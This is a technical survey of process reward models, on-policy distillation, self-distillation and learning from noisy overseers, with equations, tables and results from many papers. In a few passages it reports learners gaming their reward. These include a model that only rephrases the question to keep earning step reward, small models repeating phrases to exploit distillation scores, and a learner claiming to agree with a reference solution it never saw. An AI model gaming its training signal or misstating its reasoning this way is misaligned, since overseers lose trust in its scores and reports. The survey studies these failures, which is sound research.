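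By the theorem, any policy's advantages lead to the same optimum, but the learner reaches it much faster with some than with others. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) asked which policy's chances of success a step score should track, and they call that policy the prover.

The learner itself is a poor choice of prover. Standard policy-gradient training already estimates the learner's own advantages from final results, so adding them again changes nothing. A weak prover fails from every step and a very strong one succeeds from every step, so in both cases the advantages are near zero. Strong provers had a worse effect when Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by the prover's chance of success from that point. The learner ended up only rephrasing the question, because each rephrasing kept that chance high and earned the reward again.

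A useful prover separates the learner's good steps from its bad ones. One easy way to get such a prover is to give the learner K attempts and count a success if any of them is right, which turns a success rate of q into 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the learner succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% after a bad one, a gap of 20 points. With K = 4 the rates are 76% and 34%, a gap of 42 points. With K = 32 they are nearly 100% and 97%, a gap of about 3 points. The theory also requires that the prover not rank steps in the opposite order to the learner's own chances of success.

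Setlur and colleagues trained reward models to predict the prover's advantages and tested them with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. They always combined these scores with a prediction of the final result. Using the combined score in a search that extends several partial solutions at once and drops the worst was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. Among best-of-K provers, K = 4 worked best. When the Gemma models themselves served as provers, the 9-billion model guided the 27-billion model better than the 27-billion model guided itself.

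In reinforcement learning, the step scores raised accuracy by about 7% over training on outcomes alone, and learning took five to six times fewer samples. The best prover for both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter learners was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which the learners soon outperformed. Unlike imitation, the method only needs the prover to show which steps help. Training on outcomes alone also narrowed the range of problems the learner could solve. With 64 or more attempts, it solved fewer problems than before reinforcement learning, while the learner trained with step scores solved more.

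### Choosing a solution and training on the score

Earlier gains from training on step scores were smaller. Training with Math-Shepherd's scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for training with an outcome reward model. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, 12.9% of final answers were wrong after reinforcement learning with the process reward model, and 12.7% with the outcome reward model. Both are only slightly better than the 14.1% from choosing among 96 solutions without further training. Training made more difference when the model could write just one solution. In that case, the error rate was 31.2% with the outcome reward model and 34.4% with the process reward model.

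A scorer that is good at choosing among a model's solutions may be bad at training the model, because training changes the solutions it has to score. Before reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd picked a correct solution from the Mistral model's attempts for 37.3% of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd did worse than the majority vote, 41.1% to 42.3%, and by then the model was producing solutions the scorer had not trained on.

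Training also rewards the learner for exploiting flaws in the scorer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step scores can do this without reasoning any better. Guo and colleagues (2025) gave this as one reason for leaving process reward models out of DeepSeek-R1. They also said that general reasoning has no obvious way to be divided into steps, and that neither people nor models could label steps well enough at the necessary scale. They still thought these models were useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues' results don't contradict this, since their models were small and DeepSeek could check final answers automatically for much of its training.

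### Beyond mathematics

A failed step in an agent's work can be harmless: a search that finds nothing wastes a little time, whereas a false line in a proof usually ruins the proof. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) tested step scores in *ToolComp* on 485 questions that require several tools, such as a web search followed by a calculation. They trained a process reward model and an outcome reward model on synthetic data from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o judging each step, and had each reward model choose among 30 runs. With runs from the original Llama model, the process reward model picked a correct one 42.65% of the time and the outcome reward model 23.89%. With runs from a fine-tuned version, the process reward model reached 60.25%, 11 points higher than the outcome reward model.

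That lead depends on how the step scores are combined into one score for the run. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, and Wang and colleagues took the lowest, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. On the fine-tuned model's runs, those two rules gave 23.1% and 23.7%, far below the outcome reward model. Only taking the highest step score produced the lead, with 60.25%. Nath and colleagues explain that the other rules penalise runs that recover from a mistake, or favour short ones. But the highest-scoring step tended to come late in the run, when the scorer had seen most of the tools' results, so its score may be closer to a final judgment than to a judgment of each step. Nath and colleagues also compared the rules on the benchmark itself, which probably inflates the best rule's result, and they didn't train the agent on the scores.

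A general language model can judge a reasoning step without being trained as a scorer, by reading the step and writing out what is wrong with it. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that models prompted this way beat trained process reward models on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. ToolComp includes a similar test, in which a model sees a flawed step beside a person's correction and picks the better one. Guessing would score 50%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 80% and the smallest Llama model scored 58%. Current models would presumably do better than these older ones, but a stronger judge can still miss errors that it would make itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's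 blind spots, and that results from tests, searches and other tools help avoid this.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) consider it an open question whether a judge trained on mathematical steps can find errors in medicine, law or biology, where arguments don't divide so neatly into steps. They provide expert-annotated errors in five fields for testing this.

Step judgments are most valuable on hard problems, where, as Lightman and colleagues note, most attempts contain an error and marking one more as wrong adds little information. They are also worth collecting when people will use the reasoning as well as the answer. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete check exists, and process feedback otherwise. A program can check whether the learner's water report gives the right lead level, but it would also pass a report that reached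 that figure by averaging the wrong wells, and the town's engineers would then use the same method next year.

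## What happens when a stronger model scores every token the learner writes?

A check on the final answer gives one verdict per solution, and a process reward model gives one score per step. A language model overseer can score every token, because it assigns a probability to each token of any text it reads. A human analyst couldn't do this, since she can't say how probable each word was. On-policy distillation trains the learner on the overseer's probabilities. According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the developers of the Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 model families all use it in post-training.

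### How the training works

Each round has four steps.

1. The learner writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and gives the probability with which it would have written each token at that point.
3. Each token gets a score, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the learner's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

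With E for the teacher and π for the learner, the score of token $a_h$ in state $s_h$ is

$$A_h=\ln E(a_h\mid s_h)-\ln \pi(a_h\mid s_h).$$

If the learner assigned "safe" a probability of 40% and the teacher assigned it 4%, the score is ln(0.04/0.40), or about −2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) includes an example question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but a small Qwen model treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen model, gave low scores to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the working before it.

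As in DAgger, the states come from the learner's own drafts, but here the teacher scores the token the learner chose instead of naming its own choice. A synonym that the teacher might also have used therefore gets only a small penalty. However, the score measures how unusual a token is for the teacher, which can differ from how much reward the token loses. A harmless phrase that the teacher rarely uses can get the same score as a false lead level.

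### Forward and reverse divergence

Averaged over the tokens the learner might write, the score is the negative of a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence has two directions:

$$\text{forward: }\sum_a E(a)\ln\frac{E(a)}{\pi(a)},\qquad \text{reverse: }\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{E(a)} .$$

Suppose a draft reads "Lead levels in the town are" and the next word can only be "low", "safe" or "rising". The teacher uses "low" and "safe" equally often and almost never writes "rising", which is false. The learner is too small to copy the teacher exactly and can represent only policies A and B.

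| Next word | Teacher | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 49% | 98% | 30% |
| safe | 49% | 1% | 30% |
| rising | 2% | 1% | 40% |
| **Forward divergence** | | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| **Reverse divergence** | | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The forward divergence averages over the teacher's choices, so it penalises A heavily for almost never writing "safe". The reverse divergence averages over the learner's choices, so it penalises B for writing "rising". Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises the forward divergence and would select B. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence and would select A. A writes fewer false statements than B but has lost half of the teacher's vocabulary. If the learner could copy the teacher exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them wouldn't matter much.

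The reverse direction also suits drafts written by the learner. For whole answers it equals the sum of the token-level divergences, averaged over the states the learner reaches:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi}\,\|\,P^{E})=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,E(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

### From small translation models to Qwen3

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treated distillation as imitation learning with an expert that the learner can query during training. The researchers distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into versions with 77 to 800 million. In summarisation, translation and arithmetic, learners that trained on their own drafts improved about twice as much as those trained with earlier distillation methods. The best divergence depended on the task, and moving towards reverse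 KL divergence made the outputs less varied.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argued for reverse divergence and tested it on models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also found that small learners could earn high scores by repeating phrases, because a language model tends to assign high probability to a phrase that has just appeared several times in a row. They reduced the problem by letting the teacher's probabilities influence some word choices as the learner wrote. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse divergence "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that the teacher rates as probable. That is true of a learner whose divergence is near zero, but the repeated phrases show that a learner can exploit the score before it gets there.

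The main argument for the method is its low cost. Thinking Machines Lab cites these results from the Qwen team for a model already trained on a teacher's answers. AIME 2024 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own replication, the company fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with answers from a reasoning model, which brought it to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70% if the earlier trend had continued. By that estimate, distillation used about a ninth as much computation as fine-tuning, or a thirtieth if the fine-tuning answers also have to be generated.

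In a second experiment, which compared the signals more directly, the researchers trained the base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. It nearly matched the teacher even when all 5,120 of its training drafts answered a single prompt. That comparison excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, so the reduction in computation applies only once someone has found a good policy. The copy also may not have needed to learn from its own drafts, because ordinary fine-tuning worked just as well in a similar experiment by Zhang, Gai and colleagues.

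The third experiment used distillation to restore lost behaviour. Training a Qwen3 assistant on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. The original assistant then served as the teacher on prompts unrelated to the documents. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the company score rose to 41%.

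### What the teacher reveals, and on whose drafts

The method combines two independent design choices. The drafts can come from the learner or the teacher, and the teacher can reveal its probability for every possible next token or only for the token in the draft. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, October 2026) calculates how much data each of the four combinations needs when the learner may be unable to copy the teacher.

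Let L(π) be the reverse divergence of policy π from the teacher over whole drafts. After n drafts, the guarantees have the form

$$L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C_{\text{app}}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi)+C_{\text{est}}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The approximation factor C_app plays the same role as Rohatgi and colleagues' factor C, and the estimation factor C_est determines how many drafts the learner needs. The table gives both factors, ignoring constants.

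| Who writes | What the teacher reveals | C_app | C_est |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | All probabilities | B | B |
| Teacher | All probabilities | B | B |
| Teacher | Probability of the token written | B∞ | B∞ |
| Learner | Probability of the token written | Not established | At least B∞ · m / ln(em) |

B and B∞ measure how much the learner's policies can disagree with the teacher. If K is the sum of token-level divergences along a draft, then the average of K² is at most B times the average of K under every policy in the class. B∞ is a stricter measure, under which no policy makes any draft more than $e^{B_\infty}$ times as probable as the teacher does. Both can grow with the length of the draft, so the guarantees can still depend on length even though H doesn't appear in the table. The number m is the smallest of the vocabulary size, the number of policies and $e^{B_\infty}$.

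With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a million policies and B∞ = 10, m is about 22,000. In the worst case, a learner that writes its own drafts and sees only the probability of each token it wrote needs about 2,000 times as much data as you would expect from the other rows.

The learner needs extra drafts because it has to guess what the teacher prefers. Suppose the teacher cites one laboratory report half of the time and divides the other half equally among 999 others. A learner that cites a different report in each draft needs about 500 drafts on average to find the favourite. If the teacher writes the drafts, its favourite appears in half of them on average. If the teacher reveals its probabilities for all the reports, one draft is enough.

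This worst case may be uncommon in practice. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring only the written token worked about as well as scoring the learner's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. About 72% of the learner's most likely tokens were already among the teacher's, so the learner probably didn't have to search for tokens the teacher rated highly. However, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit of 2 to 3 percentage points on two mathematics tests when the teacher provided all its probabilities.

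### How the usual objectives can keep the worse model

Common training objectives can select the wrong policy even with all the teacher's probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove this with a two-step task and two policies. In this report's version of the task, half of the prompts mention a rumour about contamination.

- The teacher repeats the rumour in 0.7% of these drafts. If a draft contains it, the teacher almost always corrects it in the next sentence.
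- The careless policy nearly always repeats the rumour, then corrects it just as the teacher would.
- The careful policy repeats the rumour as rarely as the teacher does. But if a draft contains the rumour, it nearly always treats it as fact.

On the other prompts, the careless policy matches the teacher exactly and the careful policy almost exactly. On its own drafts, the careful policy has a divergence of 0.07 from the teacher, compared with 2.5 for the careless policy.

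Now suppose training starts with the careless policy, which writes drafts that contain the rumour. The trainer compares how well each policy agrees with the teacher on those drafts. The careless policy has a divergence of about 5 for repeating the rumour, while the careful policy has a divergence of about 20 for what it would do next. The trainer therefore keeps the careless policy, which goes on writing similar drafts. Only a draft without the rumour could count against it, and it writes one about once in 44,000 drafts.

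The proof covers forward divergence, reverse divergence, mixtures of the two and versions with a capped loss. They all fail because they evaluate the careful policy in a state it would almost never reach. A more flexible learner could avoid the problem by learning both to leave out the rumour and to correct it.

Liu and colleagues repair the objective by weighting each state according to how likely the policy under evaluation is to reach it. If policy $\pi_t$ wrote the draft, a loss after the opening ξ gets the weight

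$$\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{P^{\pi}(\xi)}{P^{\pi_t}(\xi)}\Big\}.$$

The careful policy is 0.7% as likely as the careless one to reach the sentence after the rumour, so its mistake there gets a weight of 0.007. The method caps weights at 1 so that a rare opening can't dominate the result, and it also caps each policy's total loss on a draft at 1. On a draft with the rumour, the careful policy now loses 0.007 and the careless one loses 1.

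The full algorithm chooses which policy writes each draft by applying the exponential-weights method to these capped losses. It achieves the factors in the table's first row, and no method can improve on their order. But it needs a separate weight for every policy, which is too many to store for a billion-parameter network. Liu and colleagues leave a practical version to future work.

### Why the teacher's own drafts can be enough

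The table's first two rows have the same factors, although the objective concerns the states the learner reaches. This seems to conflict with the argument for corrections, which is that the teacher's drafts don't show what happens after the learner's mistakes.

Until the divergence along a draft adds up to about 1, the learner and the teacher reach similar states, so the teacher's drafts contain the places where the learner would first go wrong. After that, the draft already counts as a failure under the cap, and whatever the learner does next adds nothing to the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the capped loss on the teacher's drafts is within a constant factor of the capped loss on the learner's own drafts. Converting the capped loss back to the uncapped divergence introduces the factor B.

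The cap is essential here too, because without it the learner's loss on the teacher's drafts can come mostly from states the learner would never reach, and the approximation factor can rise to nearly B². The guarantee also requires the teacher to give a reasonable probability to anything the learner might write. It concerns closeness to the teacher, so it doesn't cover cases where corrections help because the learner can succeed in a simpler way than the teacher.

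### A better teacher can teach nothing

A teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how much a learner will gain from that teacher. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-1.5B, with two teachers. One was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the other was JustRL-1.5B, the learner itself after further reinforcement learning. The larger teacher had slightly higher scores, but the learner gained nothing from it. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the learner closed more than 80% of the gap between them.

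They then used JustRL-1.5B as the learner and the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The learner lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored slightly higher. It fell to the same level when taught by its own earlier version. Li and colleagues conclude that the learner picks up the teacher's way of reasoning, regardless of the teacher's scores. A small model may also be unable to carry out that reasoning as well as a large one, which would make this another case of misspecification.

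The teacher's compatibility with the learner also mattered. A Qwen3 learner with 1.7 billion parameters had two possible teachers that were about equally good, and it improved more with the one whose likely tokens overlapped more with its own. Fine-tuning the learner on 200,000 of the less compatible teacher's answers before distillation improved the final result. The comparison run had no extra training to replace those answers, so part of the improvement may come from the additional data.

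The teacher's guidance also gets weaker as the learner's draft gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off answers of more than 16,000 tokens at different points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the learner's. After 16,000, the difference was 2 points. A nearly complete answer leaves little room for improvement, but long answers also caused problems in training. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. In the longest runs, the learner's word choices became erratic first at the end of its answers, then closer to the beginning. Corrections help only if the overseer knows how to continue from the learner's mistakes, and a teacher may not know how to continue from a long, confused draft.

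### How much of the gain comes from the teacher?

In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) question whether the learner needs the teacher's knowledge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode turned off and looked at the scores its teachers gave to the tokens of the final answer. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to 20% of correct answers and positive scores to 41% of wrong ones. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to nearly all answers, right or wrong.

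Some of these apparent errors are expected, because a wrong answer that follows from earlier wrong working deserves no further penalty, as in the ice-cube example. But the learner improved about equally whether Ding and Zhang trained it on all the drafts, only on those with such errors, or only on those without them.

They then removed the teacher and assigned a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the learner had given the lowest probabilities. This worked about as well as distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher. A fixed positive score of 0.2 ruined the model within 40 steps. Giving larger penalties where the learner was more uncertain raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 50%, compared with 35% for distillation.

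In this experiment, much of the benefit came from making the learner less likely to write tokens to which it already assigned low probability. The learner may also have been recovering an ability it already had. Its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens during training, and Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.2% on the same test without further training when it could write up to 38,000 tokens.

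However, suppressing unlikely tokens wouldn't explain why the same learner improved with one of Li and colleagues' teachers and not the other, why JustRL-1.5B fell back to its earlier level, or how Thinking Machines Lab's learner caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. The teacher's preferences clearly affect what the learner becomes, but higher test scores don't prove that the learner acquired those preferences.

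Other work suggests that scoring more tokens isn't always better. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) attributes harm to tokens to which both models assign low probability, and gets better results across four pairs of models by using only some of the tokens. The size of a disagreement between the models is also a weak sign of an error. In *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), 21% of the tokens with large disagreements were in correct answers, compared with 27% of the tokens with small ones.

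### A model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation normally needs a second model that is better than the learner and uses the same tokenizer. In self-distillation, the teacher is the learner itself with the solution or some feedback added to its prompt. The learner first writes an answer from the question alone. The teacher's probabilities for the tokens in that answer then provide the scores.

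*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The learner writes code that includes n, and the feedback is to leave n out. When the learner rescores its code with this feedback in context, its probabilities fall where the range goes too far. The feedback doesn't mention that line of code, so the learner located the error itself.

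SDPO uses error messages, failed tests or another, successful attempt as feedback. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only extra information was a successful attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The gains grew with model size, as one would expect if the teacher must be able to interpret the feedback.

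Zhao and colleagues gave the teacher a complete reference solution to each mathematics problem. The table shows average accuracy on four competition tests.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 28.0% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 30.5% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| Self-distillation | 30.0% | 50.4% | 52.2% |

The differences are small, and each figure is the best result from any point in training. Self-distillation's clearer advantage is that the learner had to write fewer tokens, which Zhao and colleagues estimate at 8 to 12 times fewer. Self-distillation used one answer per problem, of at most 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,384 each. Zhao and colleagues also disclose that the learner's prompts accidentally lacked the usual chat format while the teacher's had it, so some of the disagreement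 between the two may have come from the format.

### What the largest disagreements mark

Self-distillation does not seem to work by finding mistakes, because the token with the largest disagreement is rarely the mistake. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* tested this on code and found that this token was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases. In 45% to 71% of cases, it was in text unrelated to the program's logic, such as a comment.

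*TISD* (2026) reports that replacing that token in failed programs with the teacher's choice, and leaving the rest alone, repaired at most 1.7% of them. When the 8-billion-parameter model also rewrote everything after the replacement, it produced a working program 9.9% of the time. Keeping the original token and rewriting the rest succeeded only 1.7% of the time, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. The replacement made no difference for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, changing a comment may work like changing the plan for the code that follows.

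Standard self-distillation teaches the learner to prefer the teacher's token but gives it no practice continuing from that token, because the rest of the draft still follows the learner's original token. The *TISD* method therefore inserts the teacher's token, lets the learner write the rest, and trains on the new draft. Average accuracy for three coding models rose from 49.2% to 50.4%.

Letting the teacher rewrite the whole answer proved risky. In one biology run, accuracy fell from 64.8% to zero while the answers grew to the maximum length, and in one answer the learner repeatedly claimed to agree with a "reference solution" it had never seen. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found the same weakness in the scores, where a teacher with private hints introduced shortcuts more often than it corrected errors. If a teacher is told that 19 × 21 is 399, its scores may not favour careful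 working, and a learner that copies it may learn to state a number before calculating it.

Self-distillation can also damage other abilities. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compared SDPO with GRPO on a series of tasks and found that SDPO made the model forget more of what it had learned earlier, and sometimes collapsed. Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer helped with tool use but hurt in mathematics and science, where many lines of reasoning can be right. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* finds that when the teacher sees one of the learner's own correct answers, the learner does well on its first attempt, but its attempts become so similar that making more of them no longer helps.

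## How accurate must the feedback be, and what can people supply?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the overseer's feedback is right, or at least that it shows what she meant to do. In practice, an analyst mistypes a figure, a language model samples an unlikely word, and two experts disagree about which line of an argument is wrong. The harm depends on the kind of feedback and on whether the overseer repeats the same mistake or makes different ones.

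### Random slips in long demonstrations

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues model an overseer who has a good policy E but doesn't always follow it. At each step she follows E with probability 1 − η. Otherwise her choice comes from a noise distribution ν:

$$E_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,E(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s).$$

The learner sees only the expert's noisy choices but has to do as well as the good policy, so copying the expert isn't enough. If she makes a mistake at 2% of steps, a learner that reproduces her behaviour exactly will make at least one mistake in 98% of its 200-step reports.

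The number of demonstrations a learner needs doesn't have to grow with their length if the overseer is flawless, but it can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−H if the overseer is noisy, where η is the noise rate and H is the length in steps. For η = 2%, this factor is 2.7 at 50 steps, about 57 at 200 steps and about 600 million at 1,000 steps.

The cause is the same as in Sekhari and colleagues' worst case, where one wrong choice could make the rest of a demonstration useless. With a 2% slip rate, only about one 200-step demonstration in 57 is free of slips. Sriraman and colleagues proved that no method based on demonstrations alone can avoid this in the worst case, even if the learner knows η and ν and the good policy is deterministic. Many real slips are milder, such as an early typo, which rarely makes later pages useless.

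Corrections avoid the problem because the draft continues with the learner's words whatever the overseer answers. If she makes a mistake at step 40, that answer is wrong but the draft is unaffected, so her 200th answer is as reliable as her first. The factor (1 − η)^−H becomes 1/(1 − η)², which is 1.04 for η = 2% at any length.

That result requires a limit on the noise. For every action the good policy or the learner might take, the probability that the noise produces it must be at most a constant times the sum of the two policies' probabilities of taking it. Deterministic policies always meet this condition. Without it, the number of corrected drafts needed again grows with the length of the task, but only polynomially.

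### Learning from noisy corrections

The researchers' algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for every policy in the learner's class.

1. All policies start with equal weights.
2. In each round, the learner writes a draft using the weighted average of the policies.
3. The noisy overseer gives her choice at every point of the draft.
4. NAIL adds the known noise to each policy and calculates how probable her answers would then be. It multiplies the policy's weight by that probability, raised to the power 1/H.
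5. After n rounds, NAIL returns the weighted average from a randomly chosen round.

Adding the noise in step 4 means that a good policy loses little weight when the overseer slips, because the calculation expects some slips. To bring the expected squared Hellinger distance from the good policy's trajectories below ε, NAIL needs a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{H^2\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2\,(1-\eta)^2}.$$

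Going from 200 to 1,000 steps multiplies this by 25. For demonstrations with a 2% slip rate, the same change multiplies the requirement by about 10 million. NAIL is impractical for a neural network because, like other exponential-weights methods, it needs a separate weight for every policy.

It also assumes that the learner knows η and ν, which is unrealistic for a person. Without that knowledge, the learner may be unable to tell the overseer's policy from her mistakes. A second algorithm, NAILGUN, manages without it if the good policy is deterministic and the noise is spread out, so that no single action receives more than a share ρ of it. The good choice then appears with probability at least 1 − η, and any particular wrong choice with probability at most ηρ. The good choice is the most common one whenever

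$$\eta\,(1+\rho)<1 .$$

An analyst could be wrong 60% of the time and still satisfy this condition. If her errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong choices, she picks each one 0.6% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. NAILGUN's bound is then about 6.4 times its noiseless value, and it doesn't depend on H. But if she makes the same error whenever she is wrong, ρ is 1 and she has to be right more than half the time.

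### Two experiments with a noisy overseer

The researchers also tested practical versions of NAIL, which train one neural network by gradient descent without using knowledge of the noise. The main difference from ordinary on-policy distillation is that the learner drafts by always writing its most probable token instead of sampling.

In the first task, the model added 31 digits modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and wrote down every running total. For the digits 5, 4 and 6, the totals are 5, 2 and 1. The noisy overseer replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after the first wrong total everything she wrote was random. About one demonstration in 340 was right throughout. Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing useful from 3 million prompts, while the NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy.

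Ordinary distillation failed even though it also collects feedback on the learner's own drafts. A learner that samples its tokens sometimes writes a wrong total by chance, and in this task the overseer's answers after a wrong total are random. The learner therefore has to keep its drafts in states where the overseer's answers are still useful. This is unusually important here because the task's noise was designed as a worst case. Without noise, fine-tuning learned fastest, and in some intermediate settings a little noise helped it, perhaps by showing the learner some unusual states.

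The second task was GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model teaching a 270-million-parameter one. The researchers added noise by raising the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At temperature 1 the teacher solved 59.9% of the problems. At temperature 4 it solved none, and much of its text was gibberish. The learner solved 9.1% before training, but none after either fine-tuning or ordinary distillation from the temperature-4 teacher. The paper is inconsistent about NAIL, since its main text describes only the reverse-divergence version as effective, while its appendix reports that both versions ended above 9.1%.

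A teacher that solves no problems can still be useful here because raising the temperature flattens its probabilities without changing their order. The token it ranked first at temperature 1 is still first at temperature 4. An overseer with a mistaken belief is noisy in a different way, because she ranks the wrong answer first.

### When the overseer repeats the same mistake

These methods don't help with a mistake the overseer makes every time. If the analyst always reads micrograms as milligrams, more corrections only reinforce the mistake in the learner.

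A second overseer may not share the mistake, but the result depends on how the learner combines the two. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, studied a learner that minimises its average divergence from several teachers. If teacher i has weight w_i and gives response y a probability of p_i(y), the two directions of the divergence lead to

$$\pi_{\text{forward}}(y)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y),\qquad \pi_{\text{reverse}}(y)\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

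Forward divergence averages the teachers' probabilities, while reverse divergence multiplies them. In the table, two teachers assign probabilities to two answers. The expert has a weight of 0.9 and gives the right answer a probability of 99%, and the second teacher has a weight of 0.1.

| Second teacher's probability for the right answer | Learner's, forward | Learner's, reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.1% | 98.4% |
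| 1% | 89.2% | 97.5% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 89.1% | 38.5% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 89.1% | 5.9% |

A second teacher that knows nothing does less damage under reverse divergence than under forward divergence, because multiplying by equal probabilities only softens the expert's preference slightly. Di and colleagues suggest this may be one reason on-policy distillation causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. A misleading teacher can rule out the right answer under reverse divergence, despite its small weight. Under forward divergence it can lower the right answer's probability by at most about ten percentage points, but the learner will also give that teacher's wrong answers about 10% of the time.

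A teacher can realistically give the right response a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰, because it only has to give ten of the response's tokens a probability of 1% each. A veto can also be useful, since one teacher that recognises a false claim can remove it even if the others find it plausible.

Multiplying probabilities causes another problem in long responses. In one of Di and colleagues' examples, the expert picks the right first token 99% of the time. It continues correctly after the right token, but after the wrong one it chooses every later token at random. The second teacher, again with a weight of 0.1, chooses at random throughout. As the response gets longer, the product gives more and more probability to the wrong first token, because both teachers give some probability to a huge number of continuations after it. The learner's probability of the right first token is 98% for a one-token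 response and about 85% for 40 tokens, and it falls below one half at 68 tokens. With the forward average, it stays at 94%.

These are properties of the ideal solution, and Di and colleagues didn't train language models to test how closely the models would match it. They point out that the analysis can also apply when there is only one teacher. Training often penalises the learner for moving too far from its original version, which then acts as a second teacher.

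### How people rate, compare, mark and correct

Some of the most careful measurements of human feedback come from machine translation research that predates chat assistants. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 people rated 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, mostly translation students, marked the wrong words in some translations and corrected others. Both studies measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

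| Feedback | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself later |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Comparison of two translations | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Marking wrong words | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Correcting the translation | 0.54 | 0.82 |

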